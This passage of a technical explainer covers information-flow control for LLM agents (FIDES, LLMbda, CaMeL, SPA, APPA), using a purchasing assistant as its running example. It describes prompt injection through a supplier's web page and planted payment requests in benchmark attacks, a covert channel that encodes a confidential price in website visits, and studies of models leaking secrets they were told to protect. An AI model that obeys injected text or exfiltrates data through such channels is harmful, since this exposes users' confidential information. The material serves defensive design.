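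Checking in advance has an advantage over stopping a run because the checker's decision depends on labels, not on the actual prices, so a rejected plan reveals nothing about them. SPA also removes CaMeL's retry channel by calling the planner only once per request. An accepted plan can still end early if a tool fails or returns data in the wrong form, and whether this happens may depend on a secret. SPA's main text defines the check but gives no theorem that accepted plans satisfy noninterference.

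Without label checks, about 81% of trials on the AgentDojo benchmark reached execution in the mode where the planner knows the installed tools. With label checks, about 37% did, and the checker rejected about 53%. Most rejections involved untrusted results used as tool arguments, which are explicit flows. Girrens and Wang classify only 9 of the 97 benchmark tasks as having a condition that controls a later action. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many more plans are rejected because the checker tracks decisions. That share could be much higher in work that involves more decisions.

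Planning first also limits what an agent can do. If a user says "read the contract and deal with any problems", the planner must anticipate the problems before the agent reads the contract. An agent that chooses each step after reading the previous result is more flexible, but a checker has no complete plan to examine.

### The case for tracking copying only

Some designers accept leaks through decisions in exchange for more useful agents. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit Secrecy*, give this choice a precise definition. Take one run of a program and write down the assignments it executed, in order, leaving out the tests that selected them. The result is a program g with no decisions in it. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for all starting states d₁ and d₂,

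if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data

For l := h, the program g is the same assignment, which copies different secrets into l, so the run fails. The if-statement passes because g is l := 1 when h is 1 and l := 0 when h is 0, and each of these gives the same result from every starting state. Fenton's program also passes, because both of its runs assign only constants. The simple monitor that missed the leak in Fenton's program can therefore be sound for explicit secrecy even though it is unsound for noninterference.

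Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, which Microsoft offers as middleware in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES adopts explicit secrecy for confidentiality because, they argue, noninterference would be too restrictive for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. Once the agent has called a tool that might read confidential data, every later choice might depend on that data, so the system would essentially have to forbid any further calls that might have a public effect. Under noninterference, the purchasing assistant could not even acknowledge a supplier's email after opening the price list. Designers of web browsers and of TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, made the same compromise.

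The example policies for FIDES show this compromise. The system gives one label to the choice of tool and separate labels to the arguments. The integrity policy for important actions checks both, so untrusted text may not influence which tool the agent calls. The confidentiality policy checks only the arguments, against the list of people who may read them, so a secret may still influence the choice of tool.

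An observer who can see the sequence of tool calls can therefore draw inferences from it. The designers describe this leak as limited, but its size depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose FIDES has stored ten public web addresses in ten variables, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and an agent that has read a confidential price opens the matching address for each digit of the price. Each address keeps its public label, so the calls pass a check on their arguments. A four-digit price takes four visits, and the website's owner can read it from the server log. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

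Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they normally are in a language model, where text the model has just read becomes the reason for its next action. They also object that the relaxation is hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at a run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. In their own system, ignoring flows through decisions would mean deleting one term from one rule, but they keep the term and rely on explicit exceptions that a reviewer can find in the code.

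The best defence of FIDES is that an agent is unlikely to encode a price in its website visits unless somebody makes it do so. If untrusted text cannot influence which tools the agent calls, an outsider has no obvious way to set up such a channel. The compromise on confidentiality therefore depends heavily on integrity. A later version of FIDES claims noninterference for integrity, and Garby and colleagues say its theorem covers one particular agent loop, which can use any set of tools but has a fixed control structure.

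Even a perfect integrity guarantee would not prevent leaks that happen during ordinary work, without an attacker. If the user asks the assistant to email a supplier only when the supplier's offer beats the company's current price, a supplier that receives the email learns that the company is paying more than that offer.

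## Labelling a reply from its whole context

The labelling rules for programs apply to separate statements, such as an assignment or a branch. A model's reply has no such parts, so whole-output taint treats the entire reply as one value computed from everything in the context. The case for this seemingly crude approach is based on how a model produces text.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model takes a context c and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y, made of n tokens, is therefore a product:

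P(y given c) = P(y₁ given c) × P(y₂ given c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ given c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor in the reply's probability is conditioned on the whole context. When the purchasing assistant generates the word "workable", its inputs include the price list, the supplier's page and the words it has already written.

Inside the model, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, the model computes a score for every position up to that point and turns the scores into weights. In the notation of *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026), the weight on position i is

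aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))

The result is a weighted sum of the vectors (lists of numbers) stored at those positions. The exponential of any number is positive, so every position gets some weight.

Suppose for simplicity that the instruction, the price list and the supplier's page each took up one position, with scores of 4, 3 and 0. Their weights would be about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the page's score fell to −10, its weight would be less than one in a million, but not zero. If the supplier rewrote the page so that its score rose to 4, the page and the instruction would each have a weight of about 0.42. The weights always add up to 1, so changing the page's score also changes the instruction's weight.

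Real systems differ from this picture in two ways. Computers round very small numbers to zero, and *Softpick* (2025) reports some exact zeros in ordinary attention for this reason. Some faster designs also keep only the k positions that look most relevant, so the others add nothing to the weighted sum. But choosing those k positions means comparing them with the others, so an ignored position can still affect which ones are kept, much as a branch that does not run can still carry information.

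A model also applies attention many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so information can travel through intermediate positions. *Sightline* (2026) proves that a passage has no local influence on a later position if no attention route connects them, but ordinary attention connects every earlier position to every later one.

A route doesn't prove that the page changed anything, because contributions can cancel out or be too small to matter. But there is reason to doubt that the model discards most of its context before it chooses a word. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in standard models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that state alone.

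Their proof treats the distance between the two states as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because for any two prompts one can construct weights that give them different states. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same state.

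This result is about the model's internal states. It means we can't assume the model had lost all information about the supplier's page by the time it wrote the note. It doesn't show that the page changed the note, because two different states can lead to the same sentence. Rounding the weights or using certain non-smooth components can also break the theorem's assumptions.

### Why inspection cannot exempt a sentence

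In a program, copying is an assignment, choosing is a branch, and omitting is a branch that did not run. A designer can track the assignments and ignore the branches, as explicit secrecy does. In a model, copying, choosing and omitting all happen in the same computation, which produces a probability for the next token.

The model may have copied the words "pay in full immediately" in the sixty-word note from hidden text on the supplier's page. It may instead have chosen them from several payment terms it learned in training because something on the page made them more likely. Or the page may have led it to omit a warning that would otherwise have followed them. The note contains the same words in each case, and the model's code performs the same arithmetic.

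Even the note's opening, "The supplier comparison is finished", might have been different if the supplier's page had been blank, although the sentence seems only to repeat the user's instruction.

Another difficulty with labelling each sentence of the note separately is that the model's earlier words affect its later ones. If the page causes the model to write "workable" instead of "poor" in the second sentence, the advice about negotiation will probably change too. The page would then have influenced that advice through the word "workable", even if the model gave the page no weight while writing the advice.

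Finer labels on the context do not help either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses how finely to label a context, for example by message or by the website each passage came from. Finer labels give a better record of the inputs, but if the reply takes the join of every label in the context, dividing an untrusted web page into ten untrusted paragraphs leaves the reply as untrusted as before. The paper calls label propagation through language models an open problem and concludes that for now a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

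### What may depend and what measurably depends

A reply *may depend* on a document unless the way the system is built rules out an effect. It *measurably depends* on the document if somebody has changed the document and found a difference in the replies that chance does not explain. A sound label must be based on the first test, because it must also hold for documents nobody has tried.

Suppose the supplier's page contains only opening hours, and the company establishes over thousands of runs that the page has no detectable effect on the assistant's notes. This might justify confidence in those notes, but not a rule that notes written after reading the page are trusted, because the supplier can replace the page tomorrow. Whole-output taint gives the notes the same label before and after such a change, because the label depends on where the text came from, which the supplier cannot change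 by editing the page.

The dependable way to exclude a page's influence is to keep the page and everything derived from it out of the context. If the assistant had saved the user's preference for short summaries before opening either document, that note could have been labelled (trusted, public) regardless of how the model behaves.

### The rule in an agent's loop

Costa and colleagues implement whole-output taint in two steps. The planner, the part of FIDES that decides what to do next, keeps the conversation history together with one label for all of it. Whenever a message arrives, it updates the label:

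new history label = old history label ⊔ label of the message

When the program sends the history to the model, the reply gets

label of reply = history label ⊔ label of the tool declarations

Tool declarations, which tell the model which tools exist and how to call them, are part of the model's input, so their labels belong in the join. FIDES normally treats them as trusted and public. That label would need to change if a company installed a tool whose description came from an unknown developer, since a description can steer a model as easily as a web page can.

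If the reply requests a tool, the choice of tool and each argument inherit the reply's label. If the request passes the policy check, the tool runs. The label on its result is the join of the request's label and the labels on any stored data the tool may read.

The table follows the purchasing assistant through this basic version of the loop.

| Message | Label of the message | History label afterwards |
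|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Request for the price list | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The price list | trusted, confidential | trusted, confidential |
| Request for the supplier's page | trusted, confidential | trusted, confidential |
| The supplier's page | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |
| Request to save the note | untrusted, confidential | untrusted, confidential |

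The supplier's page is public, but it enters the history labelled confidential. The assistant requested it after reading the price list, so the choice of page might reveal something about the prices.

The fourth row could also cause trouble, because the web address in that request is now labelled confidential, even if the user typed it in the instruction. The check will refuse the request if the company's policy assumes the supplier can observe visits to its website. Opening the page before the price list would avoid this, provided the policy allows an untrusted request to read the price list. The note would get the same label in either order.

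FIDES allows leaks through an agent's choice of tools, but it does not separate copying from choosing inside a reply. Costa and colleagues say they propagate labels conservatively because they cannot do so precisely through a model, and they describe this rule as sound but possibly too conservative. For confidentiality, they claim soundness only in the sense of explicit secrecy, and their proof assumes a model that always gives the same reply to the same input.

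### One label per conversation

Garby and colleagues build the rule into a programming language, LLMbda, which also lets them cover models that give random replies. The language has few constructs, so they can prove facts about every program written in it. A conversation with a model is part of a program's state and carries a single label.

Two instructions do most of the work. The instruction *send* adds a message to the conversation and raises the conversation's label to include the message's label. If the message is a record with one confidential field, LLMbda first joins all the labels inside the record, so the confidential field counts even when the record as a whole looks public. The instruction *recv* obtains a reply from the model, parses it as an expression in LLMbda, and runs it with

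program-counter label = label of the conversation

The reply may be a program. If the purchasing assistant replies with code that saves a note and sets a reminder, everything the code creates carries the conversation's label, including constants that the model wrote into the code. The guarantee does not depend on how the parser behaves. Even if an attacker finds wording that makes the parser produce unexpected code, that code runs under the same label.

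LLMbda also lets a program send a message only if the current program-counter label is allowed to flow to the conversation's label. The table compares three versions of the program that tells a model x is false, sends "Set x = true" only when a secret is true, and then asks for x.

| Version of the program | If the secret is true | If the secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| No condition on sending | The model probably replies "true", labelled confidential | The model probably replies "false", labelled public |
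| LLMbda's condition | The run stops before the extra message | The model probably replies "false", labelled public |
| A conversation that is confidential before the decision | The model probably replies "true", labelled confidential | The model probably replies "false", labelled confidential |

In the first version, an observer of public data receives "false" in one case and nothing in the other. The third version works because both runs end with the same restrictive label. A programmer can arrange this by sending a confidential message before the decision.

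### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem in LLMbda is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Consider two starting states that look the same to an observer, because they differ only in data that the observer may not depend on. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities, from each starting state, that the program finishes and the observer sees result q. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the run does not finish. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities, ω, such that

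μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and the total of ω is at most 1

Suppose an assistant publicly announces "order" or "wait". When a confidential price is high, it announces "order" with probability 0.60 and "wait" with probability 0.38, and fails to finish 2% of the time. When the price is low, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39, and it always finishes. The larger probabilities for each announcement add up to 0.61 + 0.39 = 1, so the theorem allows this difference. If the low-price probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30, the larger ones would add up to 0.70 + 0.38 = 1.08, which is more than 1, so no suitable ω could exist. By the theorem, no LLMbda program behaves this way when its labels let the observer see the announcement but not the price.

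The limit on leakage through stopped runs follows in a few steps. For every result q,

|μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (ω(q) − μ(q)) + (ω(q) − ν(q))

When we sum over all results, the right-hand side is at most the sum of the two probabilities of not finishing, because ω sums to at most 1. The statistical distance is half of the summed left-hand side, so it is at most the average of those two probabilities. In the example, the distance and the average are both 0.01. If every run finishes, the distance is zero, and the theorem becomes exact probabilistic noninterference.

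Garby and colleagues first tried comparing probabilities only among the runs that finish, but found that this gives the wrong definition. Suppose a program tosses a coin to choose "order" or "wait", but gets stuck on "wait" if the secret is true. Among finished runs, "order" then has a probability of 1 if the secret is true and 0.5 if it is false. The probabilities differ even though the secret affects only whether a run finishes, which a termination-insensitive promise is supposed to allow.

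The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter. It behaves like the real one until a computation's label rises above what the observer may see, and then replaces that computation with a blank value. Its results, which provide ω, cannot depend on hidden data, because it skips every computation on such data. The second interpreter also finishes at least as often as the real one, because it skips computations that might have got stuck.

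Whole-output taint makes this proof possible. When a conversation is confidential, the imaginary interpreter blanks out the entire reply, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model used its context. If LLMbda let one sentence of the reply keep a public label, the proof would also have to show that confidential text never affects that sentence when this particular model generates it.

The theorem still has assumptions:

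- The probabilities of a reply depend only on the conversation. A provider that secretly carried information from one conversation to another would break this assumption.
- The starting labels are correct.
- The observer sees final results. Garby and colleagues model tools as functions that update a simulated world. With real tools, an assistant might email a supplier before a later check stops the run, and the supplier would then have received something from a run that the theorem counts as unfinished.

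They wrote the interpreter and the proofs in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They also proved that the interpreter matches the probabilities in the theorem if the model's replies are independent draws from the assumed distribution. The proof does not cover the network request to the real model.

### Numbers that a model avoids

The theorem shows that a whole-reply label is enough. Whether it is usually necessary depends partly on how much models reveal about material they never mention. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested this on eight commercial models in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). They gave each model a random number and told it never to reveal the number. They then made ordinary requests, such as asking for a list of numbers with as many digits as the secret one.

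For each model and number length, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each prompt. They trained decoders, including small language models, to guess the secret from the replies, and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data. The decoders received only text, which is all an ordinary customer would see. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secrets.

The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the complete number in 82% of cases from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The 82% came from choosing each prompt based on the digits already recovered, whereas fixed prompts reached 44% on Claude Opus 4.6. With eight digits, the decoders recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared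 with 10% by chance, and the first digits were the easiest to recover.

The two-digit result is less surprising than it sounds, because there are only 100 two-digit numbers and the decoder had probably seen most of the test secrets during training. A real attacker could prepare in the same way, though. The four-digit result is stronger evidence, because 1,000 draws could include at most a tenth of the 10,000 possible numbers.

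Fairoze and colleagues suggest that suppression causes the leak. A model that has orders to protect a number avoids writing it, and its absence gives it away. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would by chance)

A value of 1 means that the model never writes the secret, and 0 means that it writes it as often as chance would predict. If a model picks two-digit numbers evenly but always avoids 47, about five other numbers will also be missing by chance after 300 picks. After 1,000, 47 will probably be the only one missing. Its omission is an implicit flow, like the missing assignment in Fenton's program. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so a decoder must first learn how often each model normally writes each number.

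Several results fit this explanation. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 also leaked more when given stronger instructions to protect the number. The decoder recovered 5.4% of digits after a short instruction, which is no better than chance, and 64.3% after a long policy. But the correlation comes mainly from the gap between models that leak and models that do not. Among three leaky models alone, it fell to 0.50, which is uninformative with so few points. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely under every wording.

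The explanation also limits what the experiment can show about contexts in general. When the researchers put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect one, the decoder recovered the protected number but did no better than chance on the others. The attacker also had to know the secret's length, and replies to open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. For two models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder did no better than chance at recovering complete numbers of four digits or more, although it still recovered the first digit of eight-digit numbers from Grok 4.1 Fast more often than chance.

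The purchasing assistant's note is prose, and nobody asked it for a list of numbers. On this evidence alone, a supplier would be unlikely to recover the confidential price from the note's style. The risk might grow if the company added an instruction such as "never reveal our current price" and the supplier could ask the assistant for many sample quotes.

In another experiment, closer to the note, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one fictional user, such as a health condition or a financial event, and asked it to do routine writing tasks. A trained classifier then predicted whether a given fact had been in the context. Its advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) was 0.319. A second language model that checked the text for explicit mentions of the fact scored 0.058.

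With an advantage of 0.319, the classifier was far from reliable. It detected about 64% of the facts that were present, but raised a false alarm for about 32% of those that were absent. At the reading model's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the facts, compared with the reading model's 8.2%. The test also covered only one user profile. Even so, some facts affected text that never mentioned them. A reviewer who labels a reply public after finding no confidential content in it would miss these effects.

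The researchers also tested active attacks and found that planted instructions can make a model leak a secret in text that the attacker designed.

They conclude that a defence would need to make a model's output distribution nearly the same whatever the protected value is. This is an approximate form of probabilistic noninterference. If the secret is a short number, a developer could train the model to write it as often as any other number. If the secret is in ordinary prose, nobody knows all the words and sentences whose probabilities would have to stay the same.

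### Irrelevant text and wrong answers

The corresponding question for integrity is whether an untrusted page that contains neither an instruction nor an answer can still affect a reply. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed short texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the model's logit for "Berlin", which is its score before conversion into a probability.

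| Text placed before the sentence | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

If the score of "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds against any word whose score stays the same drop to about a third of what they were. If it falls by 2.3, they drop to about a tenth. The sentence about simulations therefore reduced the odds of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did. The model may still give the right answer after such a fall if "Berlin" started far enough ahead.

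The researchers trace part of the effect to a small group of attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel in each layer. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention from the question to that sentence. Their support for "Berlin" fell mainly because the question contributed less, not because the words about computers counted against it. The supplier's page could weaken the user's instruction in a similar way, even if it contained no instructions.

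Irrelevant text also reduced accuracy in tests on four sets of problems. The researchers added unneeded statements to arithmetic problems, unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs to general-knowledge questions, and irrelevant abstracts to medical questions. They recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average by replacing the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the added text. This repair needs a second run in which somebody has already removed the irrelevant text.

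A more practical repair stopped about ten attention heads from attending to the context. It recovered about 57% of the lost accuracy without a second run. This could make an assistant more dependable, but it cannot support a trusted label, because some of the context's influence remains and an attacker could write a page that affects the reply through other heads.

The main tests used four models with about seven billion parameters each, none of which had been trained as an assistant. The added texts were ordinary distractions, not attacks. Larger assistants may be better at ignoring such text. Still, the experiment shows that removing every instruction from a web page would not necessarily remove the page's influence.

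### The label on the next day

The rule has greater drawbacks when replies become inputs. If the purchasing assistant loads the sixty-word note at the start of the next day's session, the history is labelled (untrusted, confidential) before the user types anything, and the join can never lower that label.

The user now types the account number of a different, long-standing supplier and asks the assistant to pay a familiar invoice. The instruction is trusted, but the model writes its payment request after reading the note, so the request is labelled untrusted. The payment tool blocks it or requires approval. If the user asks the assistant to tell that supplier the office will be closed on Friday, the message is labelled confidential and the email tool blocks it.

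This build-up of restrictive labels is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. When the labels are lists of permitted readers, the list gets shorter at each step until nobody may read the result.

Memory makes label creep worse. Anything the assistant saves in the second session is also (untrusted, confidential), even if it records only the date of the Friday closure. If the assistant loads all its notes at the start of each session, a single visit to a supplier's page restricts every later note.

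## Lowering a label without breaking the promise

A label that can only become more restrictive will eventually stop an assistant from doing ordinary work. Suppose several employees share the purchasing assistant, which loads all its notes at the start of every session, and each label lists the people allowed to read a text and the parties who may have shaped it. Monday's note is the sixty-word supplier comparison, and the assistant writes three more notes that week.

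| Note | New material in the context | May read the note | May have shaped the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: the supplier comparison | Price list (readable by Ann, Ben and Cho); supplier's page | Ann, Ben, Cho | staff, supplier |
| Tuesday: "The warehouse can take goods from 3 March" | A haulier's schedule (readable by Ben, Cho and Dev) | Ben, Cho | staff, supplier, haulier |
| Wednesday: "Use the standard contract" | A law firm's memo (readable by Cho and Dev) | Cho | staff, supplier, haulier, law firm |
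| Thursday: "The office is closed on Friday" | Ann's instruction only | Cho | staff, supplier, haulier, law firm |

Ann dictated Thursday's note herself, and now she may not read it.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that label creep always takes this form. APPA is a system that checks an agent's tool calls and, when it refuses one, searches for a permitted way to proceed. Their "collapse" proposition, written here with joins, concerns an agent whose label starts at L₀ and who then reads results labelled a₁ to aₙ:

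final label = L₀ ⊔ a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ

In the proof, adding a new result to the running label intersects their lists of readers and takes the lower of their trust levels. Neither operation depends on how the steps are grouped, so one label stands for the whole history. The order of reading makes no difference either, and a later result can't remove a restriction that an earlier one imposed.

Each change to the label removes a reader or lowers the trust level, so with four employees and two trust levels, the label can change at most five times. By Wednesday the assistant has made four changes, and a fifth would leave text that nobody may read. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that once a check has refused an action because of trust or permitted readers, reading more data can never reverse the refusal.

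### The cost on a benchmark

Garby and colleagues measured how much enforcement hinders agents on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks, running each task three times. They compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. Randori's plans can contain endorsements, which are instructions to treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted.

| Agent | Model | Label checks | Solved, of 48 | Rate with 95% interval |
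|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | off | 32 | 66.7% ± 23.4 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | on | 18 | 37.5% ± 26.6 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | on | 36 | 75.0% ± 18.9 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | on | 36 | 75.0% ± 20.0 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | on | 30 | 62.5% ± 24.2 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | on | 31 | 64.6% ± 22.0 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | on | 26 | 54.2% ± 23.3 |

The intervals are wide because there are only sixteen different tasks, and even the intervals for the two agents with checks enabled overlap. The gap is clearer when each task is also tested with nine planted attacks. With GPT-5.2, Randori then completed 65% ± 6.7 of its tasks and CaMeL with checks completed 30% ± 8.1, although CaMeL's figure excludes runs that did not finish. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, so its lead can't be attributed to a better labelling method alone.

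Without endorsement, Randori had six fewer successes with one model and five fewer with the other. In three of the sixteen tasks, the agent must read an untrusted file and then take an action that requires trusted input, which is impossible without an exception. Garby and colleagues did not report this comparison for GPT-5.2.

Two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the same pairing of task and attack. The user asked the agent to make the payment requested in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The total is low largely because of Randori's design, in which the model writes its plan before seeing any outside data. In 97 of the 144 pairings, the attack needed a tool call or file read that no plan for the user's task would contain. The other 47 pairings, each run three times with each of three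 models, gave 423 runs in which the attack had a realistic chance.

No labelling method could recover every task lost to policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that its agent solved 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, and that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A sound procedure for lowering labels can help only when the action that the check refused did not need the restrictively labelled data in the context.

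### Keeping the data out of the context

FIDES, the system of Costa and colleagues, can stop a tool result from raising the conversation's label. When a result arrives, FIDES compares the label on each part with the conversation's current label. If a part's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the part and its label in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES then fills in the stored content and checks its label before the call runs.

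The supplier comparison would take four steps:

1. Fetch the price list into variable A, labelled (trusted, confidential).
2. Fetch the supplier's page into variable B, labelled (untrusted, public).
3. Ask a second, isolated model to compare A and B, and store its text in variable C, labelled (untrusted, confidential).
4. Save C as a note.

The planner's conversation stays (trusted, public), so the planner can still write a trusted, public note about the Friday closure. The comparison keeps its restrictive label because it actually draws on both documents. The supplier's page can still corrupt the text in C, for example with an instruction to the isolated model to recommend advance payment, but it cannot make the planner call the payment tool.

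Notes can stay out of the context in the same way. In Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, a plan stores each retrieved note in a variable. Later steps inherit the note's label only if they use that variable or depend on a decision that used it. An assistant built this way could load Monday's comparison and then pay an unrelated invoice on trusted instructions.

FIDES looks inside a list whenever the list's own label permits it, so the planner sees how many entries the list has even if each entry is hidden. If the number of products in the price list is secret, the list as a whole needs a confidential label.

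Hiding results works best when the planner can use the same sequence of tool calls whatever the data contains. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent, and classified 95% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks this way, but only about 56% of the banking tasks and 57% of the Slack tasks. In the rest, the planner needs information from the data before it can choose its next call. FIDES can give it a restricted answer, such as yes or no, but a policy that then treats the answer as trusted makes an exception.

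The table gives average completion rates, in percent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacks. The basic planner puts every result into one conversation with one label.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES scored about eight percentage points higher than the basic planner on average, but it did much worse on travel. Many travel tools accept untrusted contexts, so hiding the results helped little there, and GPT-4o often handled variables badly. OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of what current agents would lose. The tests also hid data based only on its integrity label, not its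 confidentiality label.

Hiding untrusted data from an agent can keep its actions trusted. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the trusted amounts and dates, but the untrusted subject lines were hidden in variables. It judged a transaction suspicious from its size without opening the subject lines, so its password change did not break the policy.

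### Making a separate call

A program can also produce a less restrictive output by running again without the restrictive input. *Noninterference through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) develops this idea by running one copy of a program for each label. A copy receives the real value of an input only if that input may flow to the copy's label, and otherwise receives a fixed default. Each output channel accepts output only from the copy with the matching label.

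Under this rule, Fenton's program no longer leaks its secret through a missing assignment. The public copy always receives the default value, say false, in place of the secret x, so it always finishes with z false and the observer sees the same result whatever the value of x.

The method also accepts harmless programs that a stricter checker would reject. If both branches of a secret decision set l to 1, the public copy also sets l to 1. More generally, if a program already keeps the promise, the method doesn't change its output on any channel.

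For the purchasing assistant, a copy is a separate model call. To get a (trusted, confidential) note, the company calls the model with the instruction and the price list but without the supplier's page. The distribution of the reply cannot depend on the page, because the page is not an input. If including the page would not have changed that distribution, leaving it out makes the note no worse.

The trusted call cannot compare the two prices. The company might ask it for a note on the company's payment rules and ask another call, labelled (untrusted, confidential), for the comparison. The payment tool could then use only the first note. Besides the cost of extra calls, the designer has to handle disagreements between copies, since one may recommend an order that the other has no information about.

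Garby and colleagues give LLMbda programs two instructions for arranging such calls. *Fork* works on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original, while *clear* empties the conversation. A helper called *quarantine* combines the two, so a model can read a web page in an empty temporary conversation and return an answer. The main conversation keeps its old label, but the answer remains untrusted.

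Clearing a conversation lowers its label only as far as the program-counter label. If an untrusted page determined whether the conversation was cleared, the empty conversation is untrusted too. Otherwise an observer could learn about the page from whether later replies drew on earlier messages.

*Language-Based Agent Control* gets a similar effect from toLabeled, an operation from LIO, a labelling library for the programming language Haskell. The operation runs a block of code, seals the result in a labelled container, and returns the surrounding program to its earlier label. The program can carry the container around without opening it. In LIO's original design, the programmer sets the container's label before the block runs, because a label that depended on what the block had read could itself reveal a secret.

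APPA applies the idea to an agent that is partway through a task. The agent can start a child branch, which receives a copy of the parent's conversation and must start with the parent's label. With a more permissive label, the child could pass on confidential text from the copied conversation as though it were public. If the parent abandons the child, the parent's label does not change, but any email the child has already sent cannot be unsent. If the child returns a value, the value's label joins the parent's.

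Kravchenko and colleagues tested child branches on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they wrote themselves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the guarded agent completed 88% of runs with child branches and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in either case. Because the scenarios were designed to test cumulative labels and recovery, the difference may be smaller in everyday work.

### Blocking attention to the data

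Someone with access to a model's internals might prefer to make a single call and block parts of the reply from attending to restricted text. The guarantee holds only if those parts give the restricted text an attention weight of exactly zero.

In the earlier example, the instruction, the price list and the supplier's page had attention scores of 4, 3 and 0. Replacing the page's score with minus infinity gives weights of

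- instruction: e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e³) ≈ 0.73
- price list: e³ ÷ (e⁴ + e³) ≈ 0.27
- supplier's page: 0

These numbers are the same whatever the page contains. But if the software calculated all three weights first and then discarded the page's weight, the page would still affect the reply, because its score would already have changed the other two weights.

Indirect routes need blocking as well. Suppose the page comes before the price list in the context. In the first layer, positions in the price list can attend to the page and store traces of it. In the next layer, the reply can pick up those traces from the price list without ever attending to the page. A general rule closes every route of this kind:

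position j may attend to position i only if the label of i may flow to the label of j

The argument goes layer by layer. At the start, each position holds only its own token. If each position depends only on permitted text after one layer, the same is true after the next, because each position combines only positions that depended on permitted text. The rule also has to cover the reply's own words, so a trusted sentence may not attend to an earlier, untrusted sentence in the same reply.

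The page's length can still leak through token positions. Many models use the distance between tokens when they calculate attention. If the page lies between the instruction and the reply, a page of 3,000 tokens puts them much farther apart than a page of 300. The software must therefore number the permitted tokens as though the page were absent. It must also stop a long page from pushing older messages out of the context or triggering a summary.

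Once every route is closed, the reply has the same distribution as the reply from a separate call without the page, apart from small rounding differences. Blocking attention may save computation, but it does not justify a more permissive label than the separate call would. Most customers of commercial models also cannot block attention, because they cannot change how the model runs.

### Choosing the inputs that mattered

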